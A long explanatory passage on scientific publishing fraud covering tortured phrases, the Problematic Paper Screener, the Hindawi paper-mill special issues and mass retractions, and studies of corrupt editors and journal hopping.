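The team also reproduced the phrases by entering the correct terms into Spinbot, a website that had been running for a decade and rewrote up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. It gave different synonyms on different runs, which explains why "artificial intelligence" also appears as "man-made brainpower" and "computerized reasoning". Developers could buy 500,000 requests for 2,000 dollars, or less than half a cent each, so spinning added almost nothing to the cost of a paper.

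Cabanac and colleagues suspected that paper mills had written some of the articles, because many had the same five sections and used the same colours in their diagrams. These similarities suggest a common source but don't show that anyone sold the papers. Elsevier had already issued expressions of concern about six special issues when the study came out in July 2021.

### A detector for machine-written text

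The researchers also suspected that authors had used language models. To test this, they ran a free detector that OpenAI had released for text from its GPT-2 model on the abstracts of the 389 fast papers and on five comparison sets. The detector scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be machine-generated.

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81.0 |
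| Same journal, earlier papers that took 41 days or more | 50 | 16.0 |
| Applied mathematics journals, similar topics | 50 | 0.0 |
| The same mathematics abstracts, translated by machine into Chinese and back | 50 | 20.0 |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal, translated by machine into English | 50 | 36.0 |
| Elsevier articles from 2021, all fields | 139,236 | 3.0 |

The difference between 81 percent and the comparison sets is too large to be due to chance, even though four of the sets contain only 50 abstracts. But it doesn't prove that a language model wrote the abstracts. Machine translation alone raised the share from 0 to 20 percent, so the detector would often have flagged honest papers that researchers wrote in Chinese and then translated by machine.

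Even the 3 percent for Elsevier as a whole comes to about 4,200 papers, far too many to accuse because of a score. The detector also missed obvious nonsense, giving a score of only 1.5 percent to a passage about football robots that recommended "dark coherent regulators". It gave no reasons for its scores, so editors could not check them and authors could not answer them. A tortured phrase is much easier to discuss, because the editor can ask why the author wrote "arbitrary timberland".

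### The Problematic Paper Screener

In 2021 the three researchers began searching the whole literature with the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that Cabanac runs. It has a list of fingerprints, each pairing a tortured phrase with the term it replaced, and it regularly searches for them in Dimensions, which covers about 130 million papers. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a fingerprint can be an exact phrase or a set of words that must occur within five words of one another, which catches variants with an extra word in the middle. Readers send in new phrases, and the team adds those least likely to cause false alarms. The list grew from 276 phrases in October 2021 to more than 8,000 by February 2026.

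The Problematic Paper Screener lists a paper as suspect if it contains at least five tortured phrases, or one that is hard to excuse, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, only 3 percent of the papers containing any listed phrase reach this threshold. The threshold protects authors who wrote one odd expression, but it also misses people who spun only a paragraph or two.

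A person then reads the paper and classes it as problematic or genuine, which takes far longer than searching. The team and other users report problematic papers on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published research. Cabanac and colleagues reported that by October 2021, users had judged 744 of the 2,088 suspect papers on the site to be problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344.

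The Screener's nine other detectors look for SCIgen text, wrong gene sequences and problematic cell lines, among other things. One of them, Feet of Clay, finds papers that cite retracted work. By January 2025 it had found more than 764,000 such papers, about 5,000 of which cited at least five retracted papers, according to The Conversation.

The number of papers flagged for tortured phrases rose from 1,694 in October 2021 to 11,945 two years later and nearly 19,000 by January 2025. On 21 September 2026, the fifty publishers listed first on the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* page had about 26,300 between them. These totals are a poor measure of how fast the practice spread, because each new phrase also turns up old papers. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, counted papers with at least two tortured phrases by year of publication,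 and reported 416 for 2018, 638 for 2019, 1,135 for 2020 and more than 1,500 for 2021. These figures are better evidence that spinning was increasing, because the same criteria apply to every year.

### How often a flag is wrong

A flag can be wrong because the paper does not contain the phrase at all. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues investigated this with their own program in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress. The program searches articles directly using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, so publishers can run it without a subscription to Dimensions. They tested it on articles from the publisher Hindawi that appeared between 2020 and 2022. It flagged 2,455 articles, and the Screener had also flagged 1,948 of those, an overlap of 58 percent.

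They then checked the top 200 results by hand. Both programs had found listed phrases in 100 of them. Another 48 were false alarms, which the researchers attributed to the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures and to faults in the Screener's queries. The new program had missed the remaining 52, partly because of faults in the fingerprints and partly because it skips figures, tables and references. So one program or the other had made a mistake in half the cases. That share may not hold for the rest of the results, because the top 200 are not a random sample and the checking was unfinished. The researchers also checked only whether a listed phrase was in the text, not whether the authors had copied anything.

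CNRS News reported that at least 98 percent of papers with two or more tortured phrases were confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment. At that rate, up to 30 of the 1,500 papers from 2021 would not have been plagiarized. A paper may quote the phrases because it is about them, as *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) does. Lonni Besançon, a visualization researcher and sleuth at Linköping University, expected the Screener to flag this essay and a human reader to clear it. Some of the phrases also have legitimate uses. "Enormous information", a substitute for "big data", might just mean a lot of information.

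Tortured phrases are harder to interpret when authors write in a second language. Besançon argues that these authors may write awkward sentences but generally know the technical terms of their field, because they see them in every paper they read. In The Transmitter's *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, Cabanac accepted that a single tortured phrase might be a coincidence or a sign of difficulty with English, but the autism paper had 25.

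Machine translation is a better excuse than poor English, since the author may never have chosen the words. *Copy Editors Can Play a Role in the Detection and Elimination* (2024) names it as a source of tortured phrases. A higher threshold would not fully protect such an author, because a bad translator could garble many terms in one paper. Finding the original would settle whether the author copied the text. If so, an earlier paper should contain the same argument in the same order and probably the same numbers.

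Human checking therefore answers these objections well, as long as the person does more than confirm that the phrase is there. Some authors' explanations make the decision easier. According to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, authors have told Cabanac that the phrases are a matter of regional style or, in what comes close to a confession, that they help with "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature".

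### Finding phrases that nobody has listed

The Screener can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed. It started with computer science. Researchers have since collected phrases from other fields, for example in the *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) project.

Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, tried to automate the search. Their program hides one word at a time and uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to estimate how likely that word is in its context. After "signal to", for example, "noise" is likely and "clamor" is not. If one word in a phrase is improbable enough, the program flags the whole phrase.

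The detector found 87 percent of the tortured phrases in the test sentences, and 61 percent of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It wrongly flagged "brain tumor", for example, and missed "convoluted neural system". False alarms would probably make up more of the results on real papers, because the test sentences came from a collection of spun paragraphs and tortured phrases are much rarer in the literature as a whole. Martel and colleagues concluded that specialists still had to check each candidate before it went on the list.

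### Slow retractions

When the Screener had flagged just over 12,000 papers, journals had retracted 644 of them, or about 5 percent. By 21 September 2026, publishers had retracted about 9,300 of the 26,300 flagged papers, or 35 percent. The share varies widely between publishers.

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46 |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25 |
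| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44 |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8 |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1 |
| IOP Publishing | 438 | 335 | 76 |

Some publishers do not record retractions correctly in the metadata the Screener uses, so the lowest figures may be too low. Still, knowing about the phrases is clearly not enough. According to the Screener's list of users, Taylor & Francis has used it since 2021.

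The share of flagged papers that have been retracted can vary just as widely within one publisher. Springer Nature has retracted 194 of 206 flagged papers in the journal *Multimedia Tools and Applications*, but 8 of 724 in the book series *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*. Elsevier has retracted 388 of 409 in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, where the search began.

In February 2022, Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* published an article that called heart failure "cardiovascular breakdown". Cabanac reported it on PubPeer in March 2025, and Sage retracted it that October, so the delay was mostly in finding it. Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026) reported that Sage retracted 34 papers from another journal in August 2026, the oldest from 2017.

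IOP Publishing was slow to retract papers even from series it had already investigated. In February 2022 it retracted 350 conference papers after a tip from an anonymous whistleblower and warnings from the Screener, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). It also retracted 494 suspected paper-mill articles from three conference series, on physics, materials and the environment (Retraction Watch's *Physics publisher retracting nearly 500 likely paper mill papers*). In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP had retracted nearly 100 more older papers from the same three series because of tortured phrases. One used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes.

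Checking manuscripts before publication avoids this delay. In July 2025, four years after the study of *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, Springer Nature announced a tool that checks submissions to its journals and books against phrases from the Screener's public list. According to *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025), the publisher will withdraw a submission if the tool finds a number of these phrases. The announcement mentions several rounds of testing but no human check of individual manuscripts. If there is none, authors whose translation software garbled their terms have less protection at Springer Nature than they would with the Screener.

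### What the phrases miss

A paper without tortured phrases may still be fraudulent. After an author complained that his paper had been retracted, Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing explained that the phrases did not appear in every paper from the manipulated proceedings. IOP had other evidence against his paper, including peer review reports that closely resembled reports on other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *The author of a retracted paper learns to be careful* (2022). Searching for odd wording also can't detect invented data in a carefully written paper, or a co-author who paid to be listed.

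Newer text generators have made tortured phrases easier to avoid. A spinner swaps words with little regard for context, so "random forest" becomes "arbitrary timberland". A language model chooses each word to fit its context, so it can rewrite a whole paragraph and keep technical terms such as "random forest". Cabanac could reproduce the tortured phrases with Spinbot but not with large language models. He pointed this out when Sage's retraction notice for the X-ray paper attributed the phrases to a language model, and Sage corrected the notice in January 2026.

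Language models can produce similar phrases on request. When Besançon had one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, it changed "visualization research" to "visual analytics inquiry". But someone disguising copied text has no reason to ask for this, because a fluent paraphrase will also get past plagiarism software.

Some people kept using spinners after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By October 2023, the Screener had flagged 1,278 papers published that year. A single IEEE conference in 2024 had 657. Cabanac worries that language models could learn the phrases from the papers that publishers have left in circulation. A tortured phrase would then no longer be good evidence that someone had used a spinner.

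## The Hindawi retractions, 2021-2024

Many papers with tortured phrases appeared in special issues, where an outside guest editor usually decides what to accept. A mill that controls the guest editor can publish almost anything. From about 2020, mills did this on a large scale at Hindawi, a publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi's staff and outside sleuths uncovered the scheme in 2022, and Hindawi later retracted about 11,300 papers.

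### Growth through special issues

The Egyptian physicist Ahmed Hindawi and his wife founded the publisher Hindawi in 1997. Its 200 or so open-access journals charged authors instead of readers. According to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*, researchers in the mid-2010s knew Hindawi for its flattering, persistent emails, and it was already using special issues and fast publication to attract authors. Wiley announced its purchase of Hindawi on 5 January 2021. *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports a price of 298 million dollars. *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”* (Zhang, 2023) quotes Wiley executives who expected Hindawi to strengthen their position in China.

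The Hindawi journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* used to publish 100 to 200 papers a year. It published 269 in 2019, 368 in 2020 and 1,212 in 2021. *What is going on in Hindawi special issues?* (Wise, 2022) reported that the journal had published 2,429 papers in 2022 by 12 October. Nick Wise, a sleuth and postdoctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed the growth mainly to special issues. One of them, on pattern recognition and computer vision, had 244 papers, more than the whole journal used to publish in a year.

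Hindawi earned nothing from rejected papers, so it gained from acceptance, just as the mill and its customers did. According to a reader's comment under Wise's post, the journal charged 2,500 dollars for an accepted paper. This is thin evidence, and fees may have differed between journals. At that rate, the 2,429 papers would have brought in about 6 million dollars in under ten months, less any fees that Hindawi waived. Times Higher Education quoted Wise's view that publishers don't see such growth as a red flag because it is their business model. The fees don't show that anyone at Hindawi knew about the fraud, but they help to explain why the growth alone did not prompt an investigation.

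Each team of guest editors also received three fee waivers for papers in its own special issue. According to Zhang, some mills used Hindawi's waivers to increase their profits. A mill that takes in about 3,000 dollars for five authorship slots would otherwise spend most of it on a 2,500-dollar fee.

Hindawi's own records contained a warning sign. *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed* (Petrou, 2025) compares how long the company took to accept special-issue and regular papers. Until 2019, special-issue papers were accepted about a week faster, which is normal when editors invite the authors. By the second quarter of 2020 they were accepted 38 days faster, and in 2022 they took 67 days on average, compared with 123 for regular papers. Speed alone doesn't prove fraud, since a keen guest editor might work faster than a busy regular one. But regular papers had not sped up much, and such a sudden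 difference across a whole company needed an explanation. The difference appeared before Wiley bought Hindawi, so Wiley could have asked about it first.

### Taking over a special issue

*Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (Hindawi, 2023), a white paper by five Wiley staff, describes the mills' method in nine steps, though a mill may not need all of them.

A paper mill starts with a guest editor, who may be an invented researcher, a real one whose identity it has stolen, or a real one it has paid to take part. An academic post makes the editor look credible even if they know nothing about the subject. Two Hindawi special issues, with nearly 300 articles in total, named a doctoral student at Hong Kong Polytechnic University as guest editor. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, asked Hong Kong Polytechnic to investigate. It concluded that the student was not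 involved and that his master's thesis supervisor had used his email account. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) quotes Bishop calling the articles “mostly meaningless gobbledegook”.

The guest editor then proposes a theme related to the journal's subject but broad enough to cover almost anything. The issue Wise examined most closely was about harvesting energy for wireless devices. Only two of its 62 papers had "wireless" in the title, and none had "energy". One was about the consumer market for table tennis, and another about teaching Chinese reading in schools. Whoever submitted the papers seems to have realized that any subject would do if the title included "AI", "5G" or "IoT", short for the Internet of Things.

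No independent expert would read the papers, so they only had to look legitimate to non-specialists, which was easier than what the makers of the gene-knockdown papers had to do. Some did not manage even that. Elisabeth Bik, who had exposed the tadpole papers, examined several in *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023), a post on her blog, Science Integrity Digest. One had "sores" in its title but turned into a study of severe acne on the legs of patients aged 40 to 79. Another described newborn babies with pneumonia admitted to "XXX Hospital". Bik suspected that a ghostwriter had left a blank for the buyer's hospital, but acknowledged that the authors might have removed the name for anonymous review and forgotten to put it back.

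Mills also add references to papers they want to promote, and they can sell these citations as well as authorship. The 62 papers in Wise's special issue cited one researcher in Jordan 139 times. In *Hindawi Garbage Sorting System, Based on Citations*, the pseudonymous sleuth Parashorea tomentella found that papers on preschool education and on virtual reality for martial arts cited a 1995 case report about jaw cysts.

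In Wise's special issue, 51 papers listed a contact email address at Ma'anshan University, although none of their authors worked there. Many of the addresses were nearly consecutive numbers, as if someone had bought a block of them. The issue received 19 papers on 12 July 2022, and 18 of them used the same email domain. An agency that submitted papers for honest customers might leave the same pattern as a paper mill, but that would not explain why so many unrelated papers went to an issue on wireless energy or cited the same person.

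Accounts that the mill controls then supply the reviews. Each review looks normal on its own, but many are copies of other reviews or have nothing to do with the paper. Meanwhile, the mill may sell authorship slots, and it may approach researchers with genuine papers who will pay for faster publication. Finally, the guest editor accepts the papers and the mill collects its money. George Washington University identifies Tamjeed Publishing as a broker between paper mills and several editors, with ties to retracted Hindawi papers.

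Parashorea tomentella (2022), in *Papermill*, described how Chinese agencies found customers for these special issues. One of them, Peipu, offered a "pre-review" service and promised 100 percent acceptance to customers who revised their papers as its editor asked. The customers, mostly staff at colleges and non-teaching hospitals, often didn't know what a special issue was. Some may have wasted their money, because Henan and several other provinces did not count special-issue papers towards promotion. Databases often don't mark which papers come from special issues, so agencies could assure customers that their papers would pass as regular ones.

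Jay Flynn, who ran Wiley's research publishing business, wrote in *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023) that Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts. In a comment under his post, Bishop argued that publishers had assumed mills were getting papers past honest editors, when the editors themselves were dishonest. Bishop's explanation better accounts for why so many checks failed, since the guest editor both chose the reviewers and made the decision.

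Hindawi checked the identities of guest editors, partly with outside databases. But according to its white paper, members of review rings had got into the databases that publishers use to choose and verify reviewers, so a check could confirm a false identity. In slides from July 2024, Flintoft (2024), a co-author of the white paper, described the industry's older approach as trust and tradition with “minimal identity checks”.

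### How staff and sleuths found the fraud

In April 2022 a chief editor told Hindawi about suspicious papers in a single special issue. Richard Bennett, a vice president at Hindawi, described the resulting investigation to Retraction Watch. Research integrity staff examined the rest of the journal and found irregular reviewing. They then used new software to follow reviewers across Hindawi's journals and found the same people at other journals. A few people had written a great many reviews, some reviews shared text, and some reviewers had returned reports extremely quickly. A larger team from Wiley and Hindawi took over in August and mapped the links between suspect reviewers and editors. On 28 September Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals, based on reviewer activity alone.

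Outsiders couldn't see who had reviewed a paper, so they worked with what Hindawi had published. Wise compared titles, citations and email addresses, while Bishop used the dates printed on the first page of each paper. James Heathers, a critic of publishers' handling of fraud, summarized Bishop's results in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, which he posted on his blog as jamesclaims. In the special issue that Wise had examined, authors submitted their revised papers an average of about 20 days after the first versions. In that time an editor had to find reviewers, the reviewers had to read the paper and the authors had to respond. This might be possible for one paper, but hardly for all 62 in the issue. Bishop's preprint also drew attention to complicit editors, whom publishers had largely overlooked, according to ISSN's *Articles Issued Through the Wiley-Hindawi Open Access Publishing Partnership*.

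Parashorea tomentella and other sleuths recorded suspicious papers in a public spreadsheet, which grew from 155 entries in September 2022 to 5,467. The papers came from more than 428 special issues in 50 journals. Parashorea tomentella sorted some of them into three clusters by the irrelevant citations they shared. For example, papers on hypertension, solar cells and keyhole surgery all cited the same 2015 article about adult education. A fourth cluster contained papers on the Chinese Communist Party's ideological and political education, and a fifth contained papers with an odd statement that began “The simulation experiment data used to support the findings”. Wise found no papers with that wording before 2020 and 329 in a single later year.

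The five clusters contained 1,717 papers, all but 73 of which belonged to only one cluster. Papers from one cluster could appear under different guest editors, and one guest editor could accept papers from several clusters. If each cluster came from a different mill, the mills were sharing editors, and banning one editor would not have stopped a mill.

Hindawi and the sleuths caught mostly different papers. Hindawi had issued 306 retractions by the end of 2022, and only 31 of those papers were in the five clusters. Most of the 306 had no comments on PubPeer. Hindawi had started by looking at reviewers, so it could catch papers that read well. The sleuths had started from the text, so they could catch nonsensical papers whose reviewers Hindawi did not yet suspect.

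### Who noticed first

In April 2023, Flynn wrote that Wiley had "identified and immediately alerted the industry" to the paper mills in September 2022. Hindawi also credited its own staff in its white paper, writing that they saw suspicious patterns at around the same time as the scientific community began noticing signs of manipulation.

Heathers argues that the warnings were public long before that. He lists articles about paper mills going back to 2014, including a 2019 description of the special-issue scam and a 2020 report from the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* that a network of false editors had targeted it. PubPeer's managers told him that users had left more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers before August 2022. He also quotes Wiley and Hindawi as saying that they did not actively monitor PubPeer, although they investigated concerns sent to them directly.

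The 2,000 comments are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover all kinds of problems, some of which, such as duplicated images, don't necessarily involve a guest editor. Heathers also dates Wiley's discovery to August 2022, but Hindawi's first investigation began that April. Most of the first retracted papers had no comments on PubPeer, so the publisher's claim that its staff found them independently is believable.

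But "immediately" doesn't fit the publisher's own dates. Five months passed between the chief editor's complaint and the public announcement, and special issues kept appearing throughout. The sleuths seem to have understood the scale of the problem sooner. Wise published his analysis on 12 October 2022, and Hindawi paused its special issues two days later. That month it also thanked Bishop and Wise for helping to expand its investigation. According to the white paper, the company's own investigation and independent researchers' findings together showed that the problem was larger than Hindawi had first thought. Hindawi's staff probably found the first review rings themselves, but they could have started looking at least a year earlier.

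### The pause, the delistings and the retractions

During the pause, which lasted from 14 October 2022 until mid-January 2023, Hindawi reassessed all special-issue manuscripts that it had not yet published. According to Zhang, a pseudonymous writer who followed the case, special-issue papers still came out in that period. Afterwards, more than 200 special-issue papers published in 2023 drew PubPeer comments about how Hindawi had handled them. One of these papers appeared in March 2023 with the Hong Kong student as guest editor, although the university had already found that someone else had used his account.

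The Directory of Open Access Journals then removed 13 Hindawi journals in February 2023, and Scopus stopped indexing six. On 20 March, Clarivate removed 19 from Web of Science. Deindexing also affected honest authors, many of whom had chosen these journals because the databases listed them. One author sent others template emails asking Hindawi to get papers indexed if they were published before the removal. Hindawi did not appeal, and in May it closed four of the journals.

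In early April Flynn announced about 1,200 more retractions, but Hindawi retracted 2,217 papers between 24 May and 19 July alone. Its total for 2023 reached 3,936 by August, according to Bik's search of its website, and more than 8,000 by December. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) noted that this was more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. Three of the fastest-growing journals were also among those with the most retractions.

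| Journal | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2022, to 12 October | Retracted in 2023, by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* | 368 | 2,429 | 437 |
| *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* | 163 | 3,079 | 585 |
| *Computational and Mathematical Methods in Medicine* | 225 | 1,488 | 423 |

### Retracting papers by the thousand

Journals usually rely on their editors to investigate suspect papers one at a time, which is slow, as the knockdown papers had shown. At Hindawi, some editors were suspects, and the editors of a single journal could not see patterns that ran across dozens of others. The publisher therefore took over the investigation and developed a new procedure between January and March 2023.

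Contractors with doctorates read each paper and filled in a questionnaire, using software that Hindawi had written for this purpose. At least two people assessed every paper, and a third broke any ties. Hindawi's staff trained the contractors and checked their work for consistency. Other programs checked for fabricated content, copied reviews and suspiciously fast reviewing. Staff also used PubPeer comments that the sleuths had collected.

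The investigation looked for six kinds of evidence:

1. a subject outside the scope of the journal or special issue
2. inconsistent descriptions of the research
3. statements about data that did not fit the study
4. inappropriate citations
5. incoherent, meaningless or irrelevant passages
6. manipulated peer review

The results fed into a single score for each paper, and Hindawi retracted every paper that reached a set threshold. It also wrote to several hundred guest editors, banning them from editing for its journals or publishing in them. (Richardson and Hong's team later looked at Hindawi and *PLOS ONE* for editors whose papers had unusually high retraction rates.)

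Under this procedure Hindawi could retract a paper once it could no longer vouch for it, without proving that anyone had invented data or that the authors had done anything wrong. Hindawi wrote in the retraction notice, “We have not investigated whether authors were aware of or involved” in the manipulation. It let corresponding authors say whether they agreed with the retraction and kept their answers on file. The lower standard of proof made the retractions much faster. Hindawi had retracted an average of 26 papers a year from 2009 to 2019, so the 2,217 it retracted in eight weeks in 2023 would have taken about 85 years at the old rate.

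The retraction notices list all six kinds of evidence and report that the investigation found one or more of them, without specifying which. Someone who has relied on a retracted result therefore can't tell whether the data were fake or only the reviewer was. Hindawi left out details partly to avoid helping the mills, and it used standard wording so that it could deal with thousands of authors quickly. Withholding details from the mills makes sense for reviewer records, which outsiders can't see, but less sense for irrelevant citations and nonsense text, which sleuths had already discussed on PubPeer.

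In comments under the first announcement on Retraction Watch, some authors asked why they should lose their papers over reviewers and checks that were the journal's responsibility, and whether they would get their fees back. Hindawi's rules allowed no refunds. Another reader replied that the authors had submitted fake papers and deserved the retractions. Both sides may be right about different papers. Hindawi's list of steps includes mills soliciting genuine papers, so someone with real data could have paid for quick publication and then had their work retracted with the same notice as the acne paper.

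Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happened. The white paper doesn't give the threshold, the number of papers the contractors cleared, or an estimate of how often they were wrong. Bik thought the retractions she checked were well founded, but she checked only a few and chose some because they were striking, so her checks don't show how Hindawi treated a competent paper in a corrupt special issue.

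### The cost to Wiley

The pause cost Wiley 9 million dollars in revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2023. Its shares fell by about 16 percent on the day it reported this. In mid-2023 its chief executive, Brian Napack, told investors that Wiley had fully remedied the problem and that the coming year would be a year of "revitalization" for Hindawi. By December Wiley had an interim chief executive, Matthew Kissner, who estimated the lost revenue for the financial year at 35 to 40 million dollars. He also told investors that Wiley would stop using the Hindawi name in 2024.

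At 2,500 dollars each, the 11,300 retracted papers would have earned Hindawi about 28 million dollars before any waivers, less than Wiley expected to lose in that one year. The fraud therefore lost the publisher money in the end, but the fees arrived with each accepted paper and the losses came two years later.

jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, adds a legal settlement of 3.7 million dollars from Wiley's accounts to the cost. Heathers interprets it as a payment to shareholders who sued over Hindawi. The footnote he cites mentions only a dispute about “consideration for a previous acquisition”. That could also mean a disagreement with the sellers over the price, so the link is uncertain.

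The retractions did not remove all the nonsense. In 2024 Heathers searched Hindawi's archive for "bosom", a common substitute for "breast" in text reworded by paraphrasing software, and soon found unretracted papers on breast cancer that had plainly been reworded this way. He also found a special issue on deep learning that included papers about benzene and a skills survey of junior software developers. He waited a few months before publishing to see what would happen when Wiley moved Hindawi's journals to its own website, and Wiley moved the papers too.

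## Growth, screening and evasion, 2022-2026

Hindawi could retract thousands of papers because it had the review records of all its journals. Outsiders checking whether other publishers have a similar problem must rely on what the journals publish. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this for several publishers in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, using editors' names, reused images and lists of suspect papers. They estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every year and a half, more than twice as fast as the number of retractions. By then, publishers had begun to screen manuscripts before review, and some mills were trying harder to avoid detection.

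### Editors with too many retractions

*PLOS ONE* publishes the name of the editor who handled each article. The team downloaded 276,956 articles published since 2006, handled by 18,329 editors. The journal had retracted 702 of them, about one in 400. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have a quarter of a retraction on average, and one or two could be bad luck. The team therefore calculated, for each editor, the probability of getting that many retractions by chance, given how often the journal retracted papers from the same years. Among 18,000 editors, a few will have many retractions by chance, so the team chose a threshold at which chance should account for no more than about 5 percent of the editors flagged.

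The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for comments on PubPeer. The team also looked for editors whose own submissions kept going to flagged colleagues, which brought the final list to 45. These 45 made up 0.25 percent of the journal's editors but had handled 1.3 percent of its articles and 30.2 percent of the retracted ones. About 6 percent of the papers they handled were retracted (roughly 210 of 3,600), compared with less than 0.2 percent for all the other editors. *PLOS ONE* had also retracted papers written by 25 of the 45.

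Part of this concentration comes from the method, which selects editors because they have many retractions. A journal that suspects an editor is also likely to recheck that editor's other papers, which raises the number. The pattern of submissions is more telling. One group of flagged editors, who worked in four countries and served between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, although the journal supposedly assigned papers to editors at random. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers that this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

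Speed was a weaker signal at *PLOS ONE* than at Hindawi. The team flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but few authors seemed to seek these editors out. The journal had once encouraged its editors to work quickly, so a fast editor may only have been following instructions.

*PLOS ONE* appears so often because it publishes the data, as Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, noted in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025). She said PLOS had tightened its screening of papers, authors and editors since it detected more mill activity four or five years earlier. The same test flagged 53 editors in ten Hindawi journals.

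IEEE conferences don't publish editors' names in a usable form, so the team treated each of 19,969 conferences as one editor. It flagged 84 for retractions and 183 for tortured phrases, and it flagged at least seven conference series for tortured phrases every year they took place. An IEEE spokesperson told Retraction Watch that its measures “identify almost all papers submitted to us that do not meet our standards”. This seems inconsistent with the more than 4,700 IEEE papers on the Problematic Paper Screener's list that IEEE had still not retracted in September 2026.

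### Papers linked by shared images

The sleuths who found the tadpole papers compared images by eye. Richardson and colleagues collected such reports of shared images from PubPeer and built a network in which a line joins any two articles that share an image. After removing clusters of fewer than 30 articles, they had 2,213 articles joined by 4,188 lines. These formed 20 clusters, the largest with 622 articles.

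Journals had retracted 34.1 percent of these articles. Richardson and colleagues argue that the rest can't be sound either, because two different experiments cannot produce the same picture. That is true of most of them, but a genuine paper would also be in the network if a mill had stolen an image from it, so some of the unretracted articles may be genuine.

The team then reasoned that if a mill makes papers in batches from a stock of images and has a cooperative editor, the papers in a batch should come out at about the same time and with the same publisher. To test this, they divided the clusters into smaller, more tightly linked groups and used Shannon entropy to measure how concentrated each group was by year and by publisher. For publication years, entropy is zero if ten papers all appeared in 2019 and about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten papers, if they are spread evenly over ten years.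 Nearly all the groups were far more concentrated than expected by chance, both by year and by publisher.

Richardson (2025), in his blog post *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, took this as evidence against the publishers' usual account, in which mill papers slip past honest editors one at a time. He thinks that mills have fairly open routes into certain journals, probably with editors' help. The pattern could also arise without corruption, because a mill that gets one paper into a journal has good reason to send more there. The image network is consistent with both explanations, but the cases at *PLOS ONE* and Hindawi show that some editors are corrupt.

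### How ARDA replaces its journals

The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) is an Indian business that sells conferences, thesis writing and journal publication. Unusually, its website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Richardson and colleagues used the Internet Archive's old copies of the site to follow the list, which grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. ARDA offered 188 different journals over that time.

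ARDA often changed its list of journals when a database dropped one. Scopus deindexed a group of ARDA's journals in 2020 and 2021, and in May 2021 ARDA replaced them all on its website. The team calls this journal hopping. Scopus later dropped 13 (a third) of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 147 (0.5 percent) of all 27,197 journals it covered that year. ARDA may have chosen journals that were already lax, or its papers may have got them delisted. Either way, Scopus was finding many of the problem journals, but ARDA lost little because it could offer the next customer a different one.

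At least 17 of the 188 were probably hijacked journals, meaning once legitimate journals that a mill now controls completely. The team downloaded the whole archives of five journals on the list, more than 20,000 documents. In each journal, between 34 and 98.7 percent of the articles had nothing to do with its subject, such as a paper on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about nursing people with HIV.

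About one in ten papers in these journals had authors from more than one country. In a 2023 preprint on warning signs in biomedical papers, Sabel and colleagues had suggested that mill papers might be recognizable by a lack of foreign co-authors. That may work for a mill that sells to doctors in one country, but a mill that sells authorship slots worldwide produces author lists that look like international teamwork.

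### Why some RNA topics have more retractions

Most known mill papers are in a few fields, such as cancer research, either because mills prefer these fields or because sleuths look harder there. Richardson and colleagues tried to find out which by comparing topics within RNA biology, using corrections as a rough measure of scrutiny. If readers checked one topic more carefully than another, journals should publish more corrections there as well as more retractions.

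Journals corrected between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of papers in every topic, but retraction rates varied widely. They were about 0.1 percent for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, and peaked at about 2.5 percent for circular RNAs and 4 percent for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. Cells contain many of these RNAs, which do not carry instructions for proteins but can affect how genes work. An author can therefore pair any one of them with any cancer, as in the gene-knockdown papers.

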